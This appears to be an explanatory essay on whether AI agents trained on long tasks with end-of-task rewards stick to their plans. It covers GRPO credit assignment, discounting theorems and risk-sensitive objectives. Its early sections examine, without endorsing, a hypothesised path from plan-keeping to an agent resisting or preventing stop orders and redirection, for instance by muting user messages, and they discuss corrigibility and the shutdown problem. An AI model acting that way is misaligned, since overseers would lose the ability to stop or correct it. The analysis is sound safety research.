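# Dynamic consistency in AI agents trained on long tasks with outcome rewards

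## Long tasks, end-of-task rewards and plans that change

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its earlier plans unless it learns something relevant to them. Someone who sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six is inconsistent if they learned nothing overnight, but not if they switched it off because the morning's meeting had moved to noon. Economists and decision theorists developed the idea mostly with people in mind. It has become relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a computer over many steps, because developers increasingly train these agents on long tasks and score only the finished result.

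Training agents on long tasks with outcome rewards might favour those that stick to their plans, since an agent that keeps changing course tends not to finish. One concern is that agents might also learn to try to prevent stop orders and new instructions, because these too keep the original task from being finished. However, an agent could stick to its own plans without resisting other people's changes to them.

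AI agents are working on longer tasks. The usual measure of task length is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty rather than running time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figures are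 estimates.

Results on everyday work are less impressive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can handle some well-defined tasks of a few days. Faisal also relays a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, that the horizon for 80% reliability on real work falls to about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The long horizons are for tasks with a checkable answer, which also suit end-of-task scoring.

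### An agent with ten steps

Suppose an agent has ten steps to book a flight from Vienna to Zurich. At each step it receives some text, such as the user's request or the contents of a web page, and produces an action, such as a search or a click. Its *policy*, here a large neural network, is the rule that determines the next action from everything the agent has seen so far. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" only for the policy. It calls the surrounding software the *harness*, a loop that runs the tools, stores notes and retries failed calls. The training discussed here changes the policy but not the harness. A stop button may be part of the harness, in which case it matters whether the policy's actions can affect it.

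An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the final score. It can end with the agent getting the right ticket, getting the wrong one or running out of steps. A *rollout* is a recorded episode that the current policy produces during training.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that its episodes earn more reward. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

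return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the next, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With a constant γ, the passage of time alone never changes the ranking of two fixed plans, as it does with many other ways of discounting. The flight task has only an *outcome reward*, given once at the end for the result. A program checks for a valid ticket after step ten and gives 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. Every earlier reward is zero, so the return of a successful episode is γ⁹. If γ is 0.99, the return is about 0.91, which is only a small reduction. On a task of a thousand steps, the same γ would shrink the reward, as counted from the first step, to about 0.00004. Setting γ to 1 removes this problem by making the return equal to the outcome reward.

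### One training step

A common method for training language models this way is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *ScRPO* (2025), which builds on GRPO, divides a training step into four parts: sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them, comparing the scores within each group, and updating the policy.

For the flight, the training program might give the same instruction to the policy eight times. Because the policy picks its actions partly at random, the eight rollouts differ. One searches by price, another by departure time, a third gets stuck on a login page. Say two of them end with a valid ticket. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO then gives each rollout an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the baseline, which in this method is the average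 of its own group:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

R_i is the score of rollout i. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. In general, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)), so rarer successes get larger advantages. A lone success among eight would get +2.65. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025) links this problem to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. For long tasks, the risk is that they are too hard, because when nearly every attempt fails, most groups have only zero advantages.

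The update works on tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes its reasoning and actions. It makes the tokens of a rollout with positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with negative advantage less likely. To keep the change small, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one, and past a set ratio, moving the probability further brings no further gain. A penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model also limits the change.

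The most important point for plans is that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes adding step-by-step feedback to GRPO, identifies this as a limitation because GRPO has no explicit way to work out which steps deserve the credit. If one of the two successful agents switched airlines at step four for no reason, switched back at step five and still got the ticket, the pointless switch gets +1.73, like every other step in that rollout. If one of the failed agents made an excellent choice at step three and then mistyped the card number, the excellent choice gets −0.58. Over many rollouts such accidents should partly average out, because pointless switches ought to turn up more often among the failures than among the successes. But the averaging gets harder as tasks lengthen and a single number has to cover more decisions. Length also dilutes the signal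 for each token. In the objective as *RePO* gives it, each rollout's contribution is an average over its tokens, so a token in a rollout ten times as long counts for a tenth as much.

Chen and colleagues found throughout the literature they surveyed that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. Researchers respond by creating feedback on individual steps.

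### What can happen at step six

Five steps into the booking, the agent has chosen the 9:40 flight and opened the passenger details form. It might now change its plan for any of several reasons, which can look similar in the transcript.

The agent might drop the 9:40 flight and start searching again, even though the flight, its price and the user's wishes haven't changed. This is a *plan reversal*, in which an agent abandons a plan mid-episode without new evidence against it. One possible cause is a *preference reversal*, in which the agent changes how it ranks two fixed options only because time has passed or it has reached a different point in the task. For example, an agent has reversed its preference if it ranks a cheap connecting flight above a direct one at step one, but ranks the direct one higher at step six, at the same prices. A plan reversal can also have other causes, such as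 the agent losing track of what it had decided.

Or the airline's page might show that the 9:40 flight has sold out, so the agent switches to the 11:15. This is a *plan revision*, in which new evidence shows a better way to reach the same goal and the agent changes its means. Dynamic consistency permits plan revisions, which an agent needs when its original plan can no longer work.

In the remaining cases, the change comes from outside the agent. In an *interruption*, an outside party stops the agent or overrides its actions, such as when the user presses stop or a monitoring program blocks the payment. In a *redirection*, an outside party gives the agent a different goal, as when the user writes that a train would be better after all.

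The message about the train is also new information, but whether switching to the train is just another plan revision depends on the agent's objective. If the objective is to get the user whatever the user currently wants, the message is guidance on how to do that, and a consistent agent would book the train. If the objective is a flight ticket to Zurich, the message is interference, because it affects only whether the agent will be allowed to continue, not how to get the ticket. The outcome reward, a 1 or a 0 after step ten, does not by itself determine which objective the agent learns.

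### From keeping plans to resisting redirection

The argument under examination runs from the training method to resistance in four steps.

1. On long tasks with a score only at the end, plan reversals waste steps and lead to failure, so training penalises them.
2. Training therefore produces agents that keep their plans.
3. To such an agent, redirection from outside looks like a reversal: the work already done goes to waste and the original task stays unfinished.
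4. So the agent learns to prevent redirection.

Each of these is plausible, and none of them follows automatically from the one before.

The flight task shows how training would penalize reversals. An agent that restarts its search at step six has five steps left for work that takes eight or nine in a clean run, so it will probably run out. With a budget of fifty steps, the same reversal would make almost no difference. The penalty therefore depends on how tight the step budget is. It also depends on reversals occurring mainly in failed rollouts, because GRPO scores whole rollouts rather than individual reversals.

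A penalty on reversals also does not have to produce an agent that sticks to every plan. Flights sometimes sell out, and a policy that never changed course would fail in those episodes, so the reward favours a policy that drops its plan when there is good reason to and otherwise keeps it. Whether training produces a policy that can tell these cases apart so well is an empirical question.

The comparison between redirection and reversal depends on what the scoring program checks after the user has asked for a train. If it now checks for a train ticket, an agent that carries on with the flight gets 0, and training pushes the agent towards following the user. If it still checks for a flight ticket, an agent that follows the user gets 0. If no user in training ever changes the request, the reward doesn't train the agent either way, and its behaviour depends on how its habits carry over to the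 new situation.

Preventing a redirection is more deliberate and more worrying than ignoring one. An agent that books the flight despite the user's new request is ignoring a redirection, while one that mutes the user's messages at step five, so that no request can arrive at step six, is preventing it. Training can directly teach an agent to avoid interruption only if some rollouts contain such a preventive action and score better because of it.

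Resistance of this kind is the opposite of *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to let its operators stop, correct or redirect it without interference. Under the standard definition, from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) in *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent repairs it or at least tells them. It preserves their ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or creates other agents. Nayebi (2026) writes that corrigibility is an appealing safety target because developers would not have to specify all of human value first, so long as the system stayed open to correction. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses the narrower idea of a "shutdownable" agent, one that shuts down when people want it to.

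Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal pursuit because an agent that maximises some quantity U will usually get more U if it goes on maximising U. By default, such an agent therefore has an incentive to resist anyone who would change its goal, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different one. Thornley proved theorems that support this view, including one showing that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence a shutdown button, though he still expects a solution. Holtman (2019) is more optimistic, and in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* offers a design for a safety layer, with a proof, that is meant to make even arbitrarily advanced utility maximisers corrigible.

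## Which reward objectives never reverse their own plans

An agent can pursue some reward objectives perfectly, learn nothing new along the way, and still drop at step six the plan that was best at step one. Other objectives never lead to such reversals. The difference is in how the objectives weigh rewards that arrive at different times.

### Why the rest of an optimal plan is optimal

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) studied problems in which each decision in a series changes the situation for the next. His first model has N decisions and a score that depends only on the final state, much like an outcome reward.

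Comparing every possible sequence of decisions quickly becomes hopeless. An agent with ten steps and 20 possible actions at each has about ten trillion sequences to choose from. Bellman looked instead for a rule that gives the best decision in the current state, and worked it out one step at a time:

f_N(p) = maximum over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p))

Here p is the current state, T_k(p) is the state that decision k leads to, and f_N(p) is the best final score the agent can reach from p with N decisions left. With one decision left, the agent picks the best final state. It uses those values to find the best decision with two left, and so on back to the start. If outcomes are partly random, the average score replaces the score.

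The recursion relies on Bellman's *principle of optimality*: in an optimal plan, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. Suppose a plan for booking the flight reaches the passenger details form at step six in 80% of episodes. From there, carrying on succeeds 90% of the time and restarting the search succeeds 30% of the time. If the plan restarts, these episodes add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to its overall success rate. Replacing the restart with carrying on raises that to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the plan with the restart wasn't optimal at step one either. The same kind of replacement works in any state the plan has some chance of reaching, so an optimal plan must continue in the best way from each of them.

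A plan here is a whole policy, which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, so changing course in response to events is part of carrying it out. But the principle doesn't constrain what the policy would do in states it never reaches, because a bad continuation there doesn't lower expected reward. If training never contains a redirection, the state after one is among these unreached states.

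The swap also assumes that the agent values the continuation at step six by the same standard as at step one. Bellman's final score meets this condition. The principle extends to payoffs that add up along the way, the case in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dynamic programming*, but only if the agent keeps the relative weights of those payoffs the same. Discounting can change those weights.

### Delays and dates

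Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time will follow the plan when free to reconsider it. In his model, the person will generally depart from the plan even though there is no uncertainty and their expectations all come true. This happens because the weight they give a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

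A date can also matter for its own sake. Strotz might put extra weight on drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. If the weight depends on how far away the day is, it changes as the day approaches. Strotz showed that a person will still follow the original plan if they discount all future dates at a constant rate, which he called the harmony case. For example, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will face the same decision again in 1957. They will make the same choice if 1958 still counts for as much relative to 1957 as it did the year before, and a constant rate guarantees this.

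According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have 100 dollars at once than 110 the next day. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal. In its simplest form, it gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay), with the delay here in days. The table compares this weighting with a constant discount factor of 0.95 per day.

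| Discounting | Day of choice | Value of 100 dollars on day 30 | Value of 110 dollars on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Day 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Hyperbolic | Day 30 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.95 per day | Day 0 | 21.46 | 22.43 |
| 0.95 per day | Day 30 | 100 | 104.50 |

The hyperbolic agent initially prefers the 110 dollars. On day 21 the two payments tie at a value of 10, and after that it prefers the 100 dollars. This is a preference reversal because neither payment has changed. Seen from day 0, the extra day of waiting lowers the weight by only 3%, but seen from day 30 it cuts the weight in half. For an agent with a constant daily discount factor of 0.95, the later payment is worth 4.5% more on every day. A consistent agent can still be impatient, and one with a factor of 0.9 prefers the 100 dollars throughout because 110 × 0.9 is 99.

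A reversal can also leave an agent worse off than if it had never started the plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while going home is worth 0, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising has weight 1 and the benefits have weight 1/2, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The agent goes home with a total reward of −1. An agent that foresaw this could skip the purchase or find a way to commit itself to exercising. The episode never lasts more than three steps, so limiting an episode's length is not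 enough to rule out reversals.

### The exact condition

Lattimore and Hutter allowed the agent to use a different set of weights at every step. At step k it has a *discount vector*, a list of weights dᵏ_t for the rewards at each time t, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected weighted sum from then on. The family of vectors is time-consistent if, in every environment, all of the vectors in use so far agree on the best policy from any point. Their main theorem gives the exact condition. For each k there must be a positive number α_k such that

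dᵏ_t = α_k d¹_t for all t ≥ k

Each later vector must be a rescaled copy of the first for the rewards still to come. The agent may give more or less weight to the future as a whole, but the ratios between the weights on future dates must stay the same.

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

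The other direction requires showing that any other family of vectors produces a reversal somewhere. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the neater proof. Suppose the vectors for steps 1 and k give different relative weights to two later dates, t₁ and t₂, and the agent must choose at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. It prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the weight of t₂ divided by the weight of t₁. This threshold differs between the two vectors, so if r lies between the two values, the agent plans one choice at step 1 and makes the other at step k. A separate argument covers weights of zero.

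The two payments are an example of this construction. The ratio of the earlier payment to the later one is r = 100/110, or about 0.91. On day 0, r is below the hyperbolic threshold of 31/32, or about 0.97, so the agent plans to wait for the later payment. By day 30, the threshold has fallen to 0.5, which is below r, so the agent takes the earlier payment.

Strotz's result follows as a special case. If a weight depends only on delay, call it w(n) for a delay of n steps. At step 2 every future reward is one step closer than it was at step 1, so the theorem requires

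w(n) = α w(n + 1) for every n, with the same α

Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by 1/α. If we call this factor γ, then w(n) = γⁿ w(0), which is exponential or *geometric* discounting, the kind in the usual definition of the return. No discounting (γ = 1) also qualifies. Under any other function of delay, Bellman's recursion fails in its usual form. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) shows that the continuous-time version of the recursion then gains a term that depends on the whole solution.

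Weights that depend on the date as well as the delay give more possibilities:

| Discounting | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| None | 1 | Yes |
| Fixed end | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β > 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |

An agent with power discounting becomes more far-sighted as it ages but never changes its plans, because its first discount vector already contains the relative weights it will later give to future rewards.

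An agent that discounts geometrically at every step can still be inconsistent if its discount factor changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* considers such an agent, which has a different objective at each step. If its factor were 0.95 on day 0 and 0.9 on day 30, it would reverse its choice between the two payments.

However, a hyperbolic curve doesn't always cause reversals. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives one from a constant risk that the reward will become unavailable, when the agent doesn't know the size of that risk. In this model, an agent that has reached day 30 weights each later day by the chance that the reward will still be available then, given that it is still available on day 30. This divides all of the original weights by the same number, as the theorem requires.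 On day 30, the agent would therefore value the 110 dollars at 110 × 31/32, or about 107 dollars, and wait. The reversal happens only if the agent restarts the curve from a delay of zero every day.

### Postponing for ever

The most extreme example in Lattimore and Hutter's work is an agent that looks two steps ahead. At each step it can wait or collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and plans to wait once and then collect. At the second step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next, and makes the same plan again. This repeats at every step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

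At step 1 the agent's window covers steps 1 and 2, and at step 2 it covers steps 2 and 3. The weight of step 3 therefore changes from 0 to 1, and no rescaling can turn 0 into 1. If the window had a fixed end at step 10, steps would drop out as they passed but no new ones would enter. An agent with that window would plan from the start to collect 10/11 at step 10, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would plan to collect 4/5 at step 4. Both would keep to their plans. With neither discounting nor a fixed end, there is no best plan, because waiting one more step is always better. The theorem therefore covers undiscounted objectives only in environments that exclude such cases.

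Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth and rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games reward postponement in this way.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reproduced the endless postponement in a simulation. The planning program had a perfect model of its environment and could either take a reward of 4 at once or spend six steps working towards a reward of 1,000. In one hyperbolic setting, it planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. It never did, and ended up with 792 instead of the possible 33,000. No other hyperbolic setting produced an inconsistent action, and neither did any geometric discount factor. An inconsistent objective makes reversals possible, but whether they occur also depends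 on the rewards available.

With power discounting, the same program took small rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the large ones. The researchers compared each action with the plan from one step earlier and found no inconsistency, so a change in behaviour over time can be part of the plan.

### How much a small inconsistency costs

Taken literally, the rescaling condition is fragile, since a rounding error is enough to break it. Lattimore and Hutter therefore worked out a limit on the damage. They measured the agent's *regret*, the value it loses, by the standard of its first vector, when it replans at every step instead of following its original plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

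ε + Δ₁,₂ + Δ₂,₃ + … + Δ_{t−1,t}

Each Δ is the total difference between the weights at two consecutive steps, counting only future rewards. The step t is late enough that everything after it is worth at most ε under the first vector.

A planner that discounts by 0.95 per step but can look only 100 steps ahead is inconsistent, because its horizon moves. But the rewards that enter its window at each step have tiny weights, so its regret is at most about 0.12, when the most it could earn is about 19. The agent that looked two steps ahead had no similarly small bound on its regret, because each new step entered its window with full weight.

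The bound is a sum over steps, so small changes in the weights can add up on a long task. Lattimore and Hutter also constructed an environment in which the loss comes close to the bound and the agent ends up with nothing of value by its original standard.

### The objective of language-model agents

Language-model agents usually train on an objective that meets the condition. They receive an outcome reward, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), often with a limit of T turns, as in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *EPO* (2025) trains agents without discounting on the text-based environments ALFWorld and SciWorld.

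In the fixed-end case, the weights are 1 up to step T and 0 afterwards, whichever step the agent is at, so every vector equals the first and α_k is always 1. Bellman's principle leads to the same conclusion. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of any partly finished episode is the probability of success from there, as in *TreeHCA* (2026). At both step one and step six, the agent's objective is to maximize the chance of a valid ticket.

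GRPO complicates this slightly, because it doesn't maximise the success rate itself. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective is close to the average of arcsin(√p) over questions, where p is the probability of success on each question. Since this function rises with p, the best policy for any single task is still the one most likely to succeed. The arcsine can matter when a network can't do well on every task at once, because it changes how much a gain on one task counts relative to a loss on another.

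If the reward could arrive only at step T, the choice of discount function would hardly matter, because any positive weight on a single date leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But agents can often finish early. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode ends when the agent signals completion or reaches the turn limit. Suppose the flight agent can buy at step seven with a 60% chance of getting the right ticket, or check the details first and buy at step ten with a 90% chance. Without discounting, checking is better at every point. With hyperbolic weights, checking is slightly better when evaluated from step one (0.090 against 0.086), but at step six the quick purchase is well ahead (0.30 against 0.18), so the agent would plan to check and then buy without checking.

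Discounting by a constant factor below 1 keeps the objective consistent but makes it favour earlier rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies such a factor for each turn. *ProCredit* (2026) works out the effect of adding a turn that changes nothing. With a factor of 0.95, the turn lowers the value of all later rewards by 5%, and with a factor of 1, it has no effect on their value.

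The undiscounted objective therefore lets the agent dither when the step budget is generous. Time-consistency requires only that the agent's original plan remain optimal throughout, and it does, but a pointless detour that ends with the same ticket is also optimal. The outcome reward rules out a plan reversal only if the reversal lowers the chance of success.

With a fixed end, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. The flight agent should check the details when it has eight steps left, but just buy when it has one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the end of an episode appears random to an agent that can't see the remaining time. The agent therefore has to observe the remaining time or be able to infer it. A language model that sees the whole history can count its turns, but it also needs to know the limit.

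### Optimal policies and trained ones

These theorems all describe policies that are optimal for their objective. They show that an agent that maximised the outcome reward would never have to undo a plan, but not that training produces such an agent. Training improves the policy from a limited number of rollouts and scores each choice by how well the current policy does from there. In *TreeHCA*, for example, the success probabilities are those of the policy that collected the rollouts. If that policy often fills in the payment form wrongly, a detour that avoids the form can earn a positive advantage, even though a better agent would not need it.

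There is also evidence that language models lack stable preferences about time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models with 960 prompts each, varying the time horizon, the size of the rewards, the order of the options, the labels and the context, and concluded that the models lack the "stable, coherent preference functions" that characterise human discounting. Each choice was a response to a separate prompt, so the results may poorly predict what a model does in the middle of a long task. But if a model's choice depends on which option comes first, it has no fixed ranking that could be consistent or inconsistent over time.

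## What makes an optimal plan reverse itself

Hyperbolic discounting is one of several reasons an agent might abandon an optimal plan. An agent with a constant discount factor, or none, can still do so if it scores plans by something other than their average return, if it forgets what it has already done, or if its network can't treat different situations differently. An objective other than average return can itself be inconsistent, so that even a perfect agent would want to change its plan partway through. Forgetting and limited networks make the objective harder to follow without changing it.

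### Objectives that are not averages

Suppose an agent receives 30 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. The agent dislikes risk, so it scores a plan by the mean payoff minus 0.1 times the variance.

| When the agent evaluates | Choice on tails | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Gamble | 17.5 | 168.75 | 0.625 |
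| At the start | Sure 4 | 17 | 169 | 0.1 |
| After tails | Gamble | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| After tails | Sure 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent plans to gamble if the coin lands tails, but when it sees tails, it takes the 4 instead. Seeing tails is no evidence against the plan, because the plan already covered that case.

The total variance is the average variance within the heads and tails branches plus the variance between their means. Gambling adds 12.5 to the variance within branches, because tails comes up half the time and the gamble has a variance of 25. But it also raises the mean after tails from 4 to 5, closer to the 30 after heads, which lowers the variance between branches from 169 to 156.25. Before the coin flip, planning to gamble after tails therefore reduces the total variance by 0.25. After tails, the 30 is no longer possible, so only the gamble's own variance counts.

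The mean doesn't have this problem, because the overall mean is the average of the branch means, so improving one branch's mean always improves the whole. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) traces the inconsistency to the variance, which lacks this "smoothing property", and according to *Who Are I* (2021), every mean-variance objective is inconsistent in this way. An investor's original policy still stays optimal if the trade-off between mean and variance shifts with wealth in a particular way. In the coin example, the weight on variance would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.04 after tails.

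An agent that judges plans by their worst outcomes can also reverse its plan. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level 0.1 is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe an agent that gets 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in a state B, where it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is everything that happens at B, so the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, against 0 for the safe plan. Once the agent is at B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is the −2, so the agent takes the sure 0. The level is still 0.1, but the gamble's CVaR now depends only on an outcome that had a 1% chance at the start.

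One repair is to raise the level from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches B, which makes it carry out its original plan. Another is to apply CVaR one step at a time, to the value of the next step instead of the whole distribution of outcomes. This *nested* CVaR is consistent if there is a single optimal plan, but its caution compounds with each step. In a variant of the example, the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains that consistency is not guaranteed when several plans tie for optimal, which can happen because CVaR ignores differences outside the tail. Putting some weight on the plain average fixes this.

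*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a given policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which it is time-consistent. This kind of consistency is therefore easy to achieve, so we can infer little from an agent keeping to its plans about which risks it will take.

Risk aversion can look like commitment. In Gagne and Dayan's simulations, when an option stopped giving rewards, a risk-averse learner stayed with it for up to three trials longer than a risk-neutral one, because the risk-averse learner was more uncertain about the alternative.

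### Unknown probabilities

An agent may also be averse to *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) builds an example on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. After a coin toss, the agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. It chooses between red and black if the coin shows heads, and between red and yellow if it shows tails. A correct bet pays 100, and choosing black or yellow earns a small bonus.

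Betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow, because those colors together make up two thirds of the balls and the coin is equally likely to select either one. Always betting on red also wins with probability 1/3 but doesn't earn the bonus, so the agent plans to avoid red. But once the coin lands heads, following the plan means betting on black, which could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3, so the agent switches to red.

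Changing the set of probabilities that an agent considers can also make it reverse its plan. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) gives an example in which the world is in a high or a low state, and the agent judges each option by its lowest expected payoff across a range of probabilities. At first, the probability of the high state ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. After a favourable signal, updating each probability by Bayes' rule gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90. An investment that pays 1 in the high state and −1 in the low state is then worth 0.26 at worst, less than a safe payoff of 0.3. But if the agent instead builds a new range around its latest best estimate of 0.8, say 0.7 to 0.9, the investment is worth 0.4 at worst, and the agent drops its plan to take the safe payoff.

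Yan proves that if the possible evidence is rich enough, no method of building ranges can simultaneously keep some ambiguity, narrow the whole range down to the truth as data arrive, and always agree with the range the agent would have inherited from its earlier self. A disagreement between the two ranges can change the agent's decision, though it does not always do so.

Jaffray describes the general difficulty in terms of two properties, sticking to a plan and considering only what may still happen. An agent that maximises expected utility can do both, but an agent with one of these other criteria has to give up one. If it gambles after tails as planned, it is still taking into account the 30 it didn't win. Bellman's recursion needs both properties, so it no longer finds the best plan for such an agent.

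Language-model agents mostly avoid this problem because their training averages rewards of 0 or 1. With only two possible scores, even a variance penalty is harmless. If p is the chance of success, the penalised score p − 0.1p(1 − p) rises with p, so the agent still ranks plans by their chance of success at every step. CVaR can rank two plans equally, but it never ranks the one less likely to succeed higher. The problem returns with graded scores, and ambiguity aversion causes it even for all-or-nothing bets, as the urn example shows.

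Whether the plan reverses also depends on the training method. A method that adjusts the policy to raise the score of whole episodes optimizes for the best score at the start, and in the coin example the policy with that score gambles after tails. The reversal appears if the method reapplies the risk measure at each state, or if the agent redoes the calculation mid-task.

### The absent-minded driver

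The best-known reversal through lost memory comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar planning the trip home. Taking the first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both leads to a motel (1). The driver cannot tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one, so a single rule has to serve for both. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

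p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now the driver reaches a junction and thinks again. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times out of three, so the credence in being at the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. With that credence, the expected payoff seems to be

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

and the best p is 1/3. Yet the driver has learned nothing, having known all along that a junction would come. Continuing with probability 1/3 at both junctions would in fact lower the expected payoff to 1. Only one rule survives this kind of recalculation, which is to continue with probability 4/9, and it is worth about 1.19.

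*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replies that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. A driver at one junction controls only what happens there. The recalculation wrongly lets the driver reset p at both junctions while keeping a credence based on the old p.

If the driver instead takes the behaviour at the other junction as given, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is the expected payoff of arriving at the second junction and following the plan there. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves the general result that if a plan is optimal beforehand, no one-off change to it is profitable at the time of acting.

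The driver's beliefs do shift, but such a shift can happen even when there is no decision to make. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) replaces the driver with a passenger in a car that exits at random, and argues that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

Piccione and Rubinstein accepted that the paradox disappears under this assumption, but not that it is the only reasonable one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why the driver's decision to exit more often at the current intersection would be no evidence about what the same driver will do in identical circumstances later.

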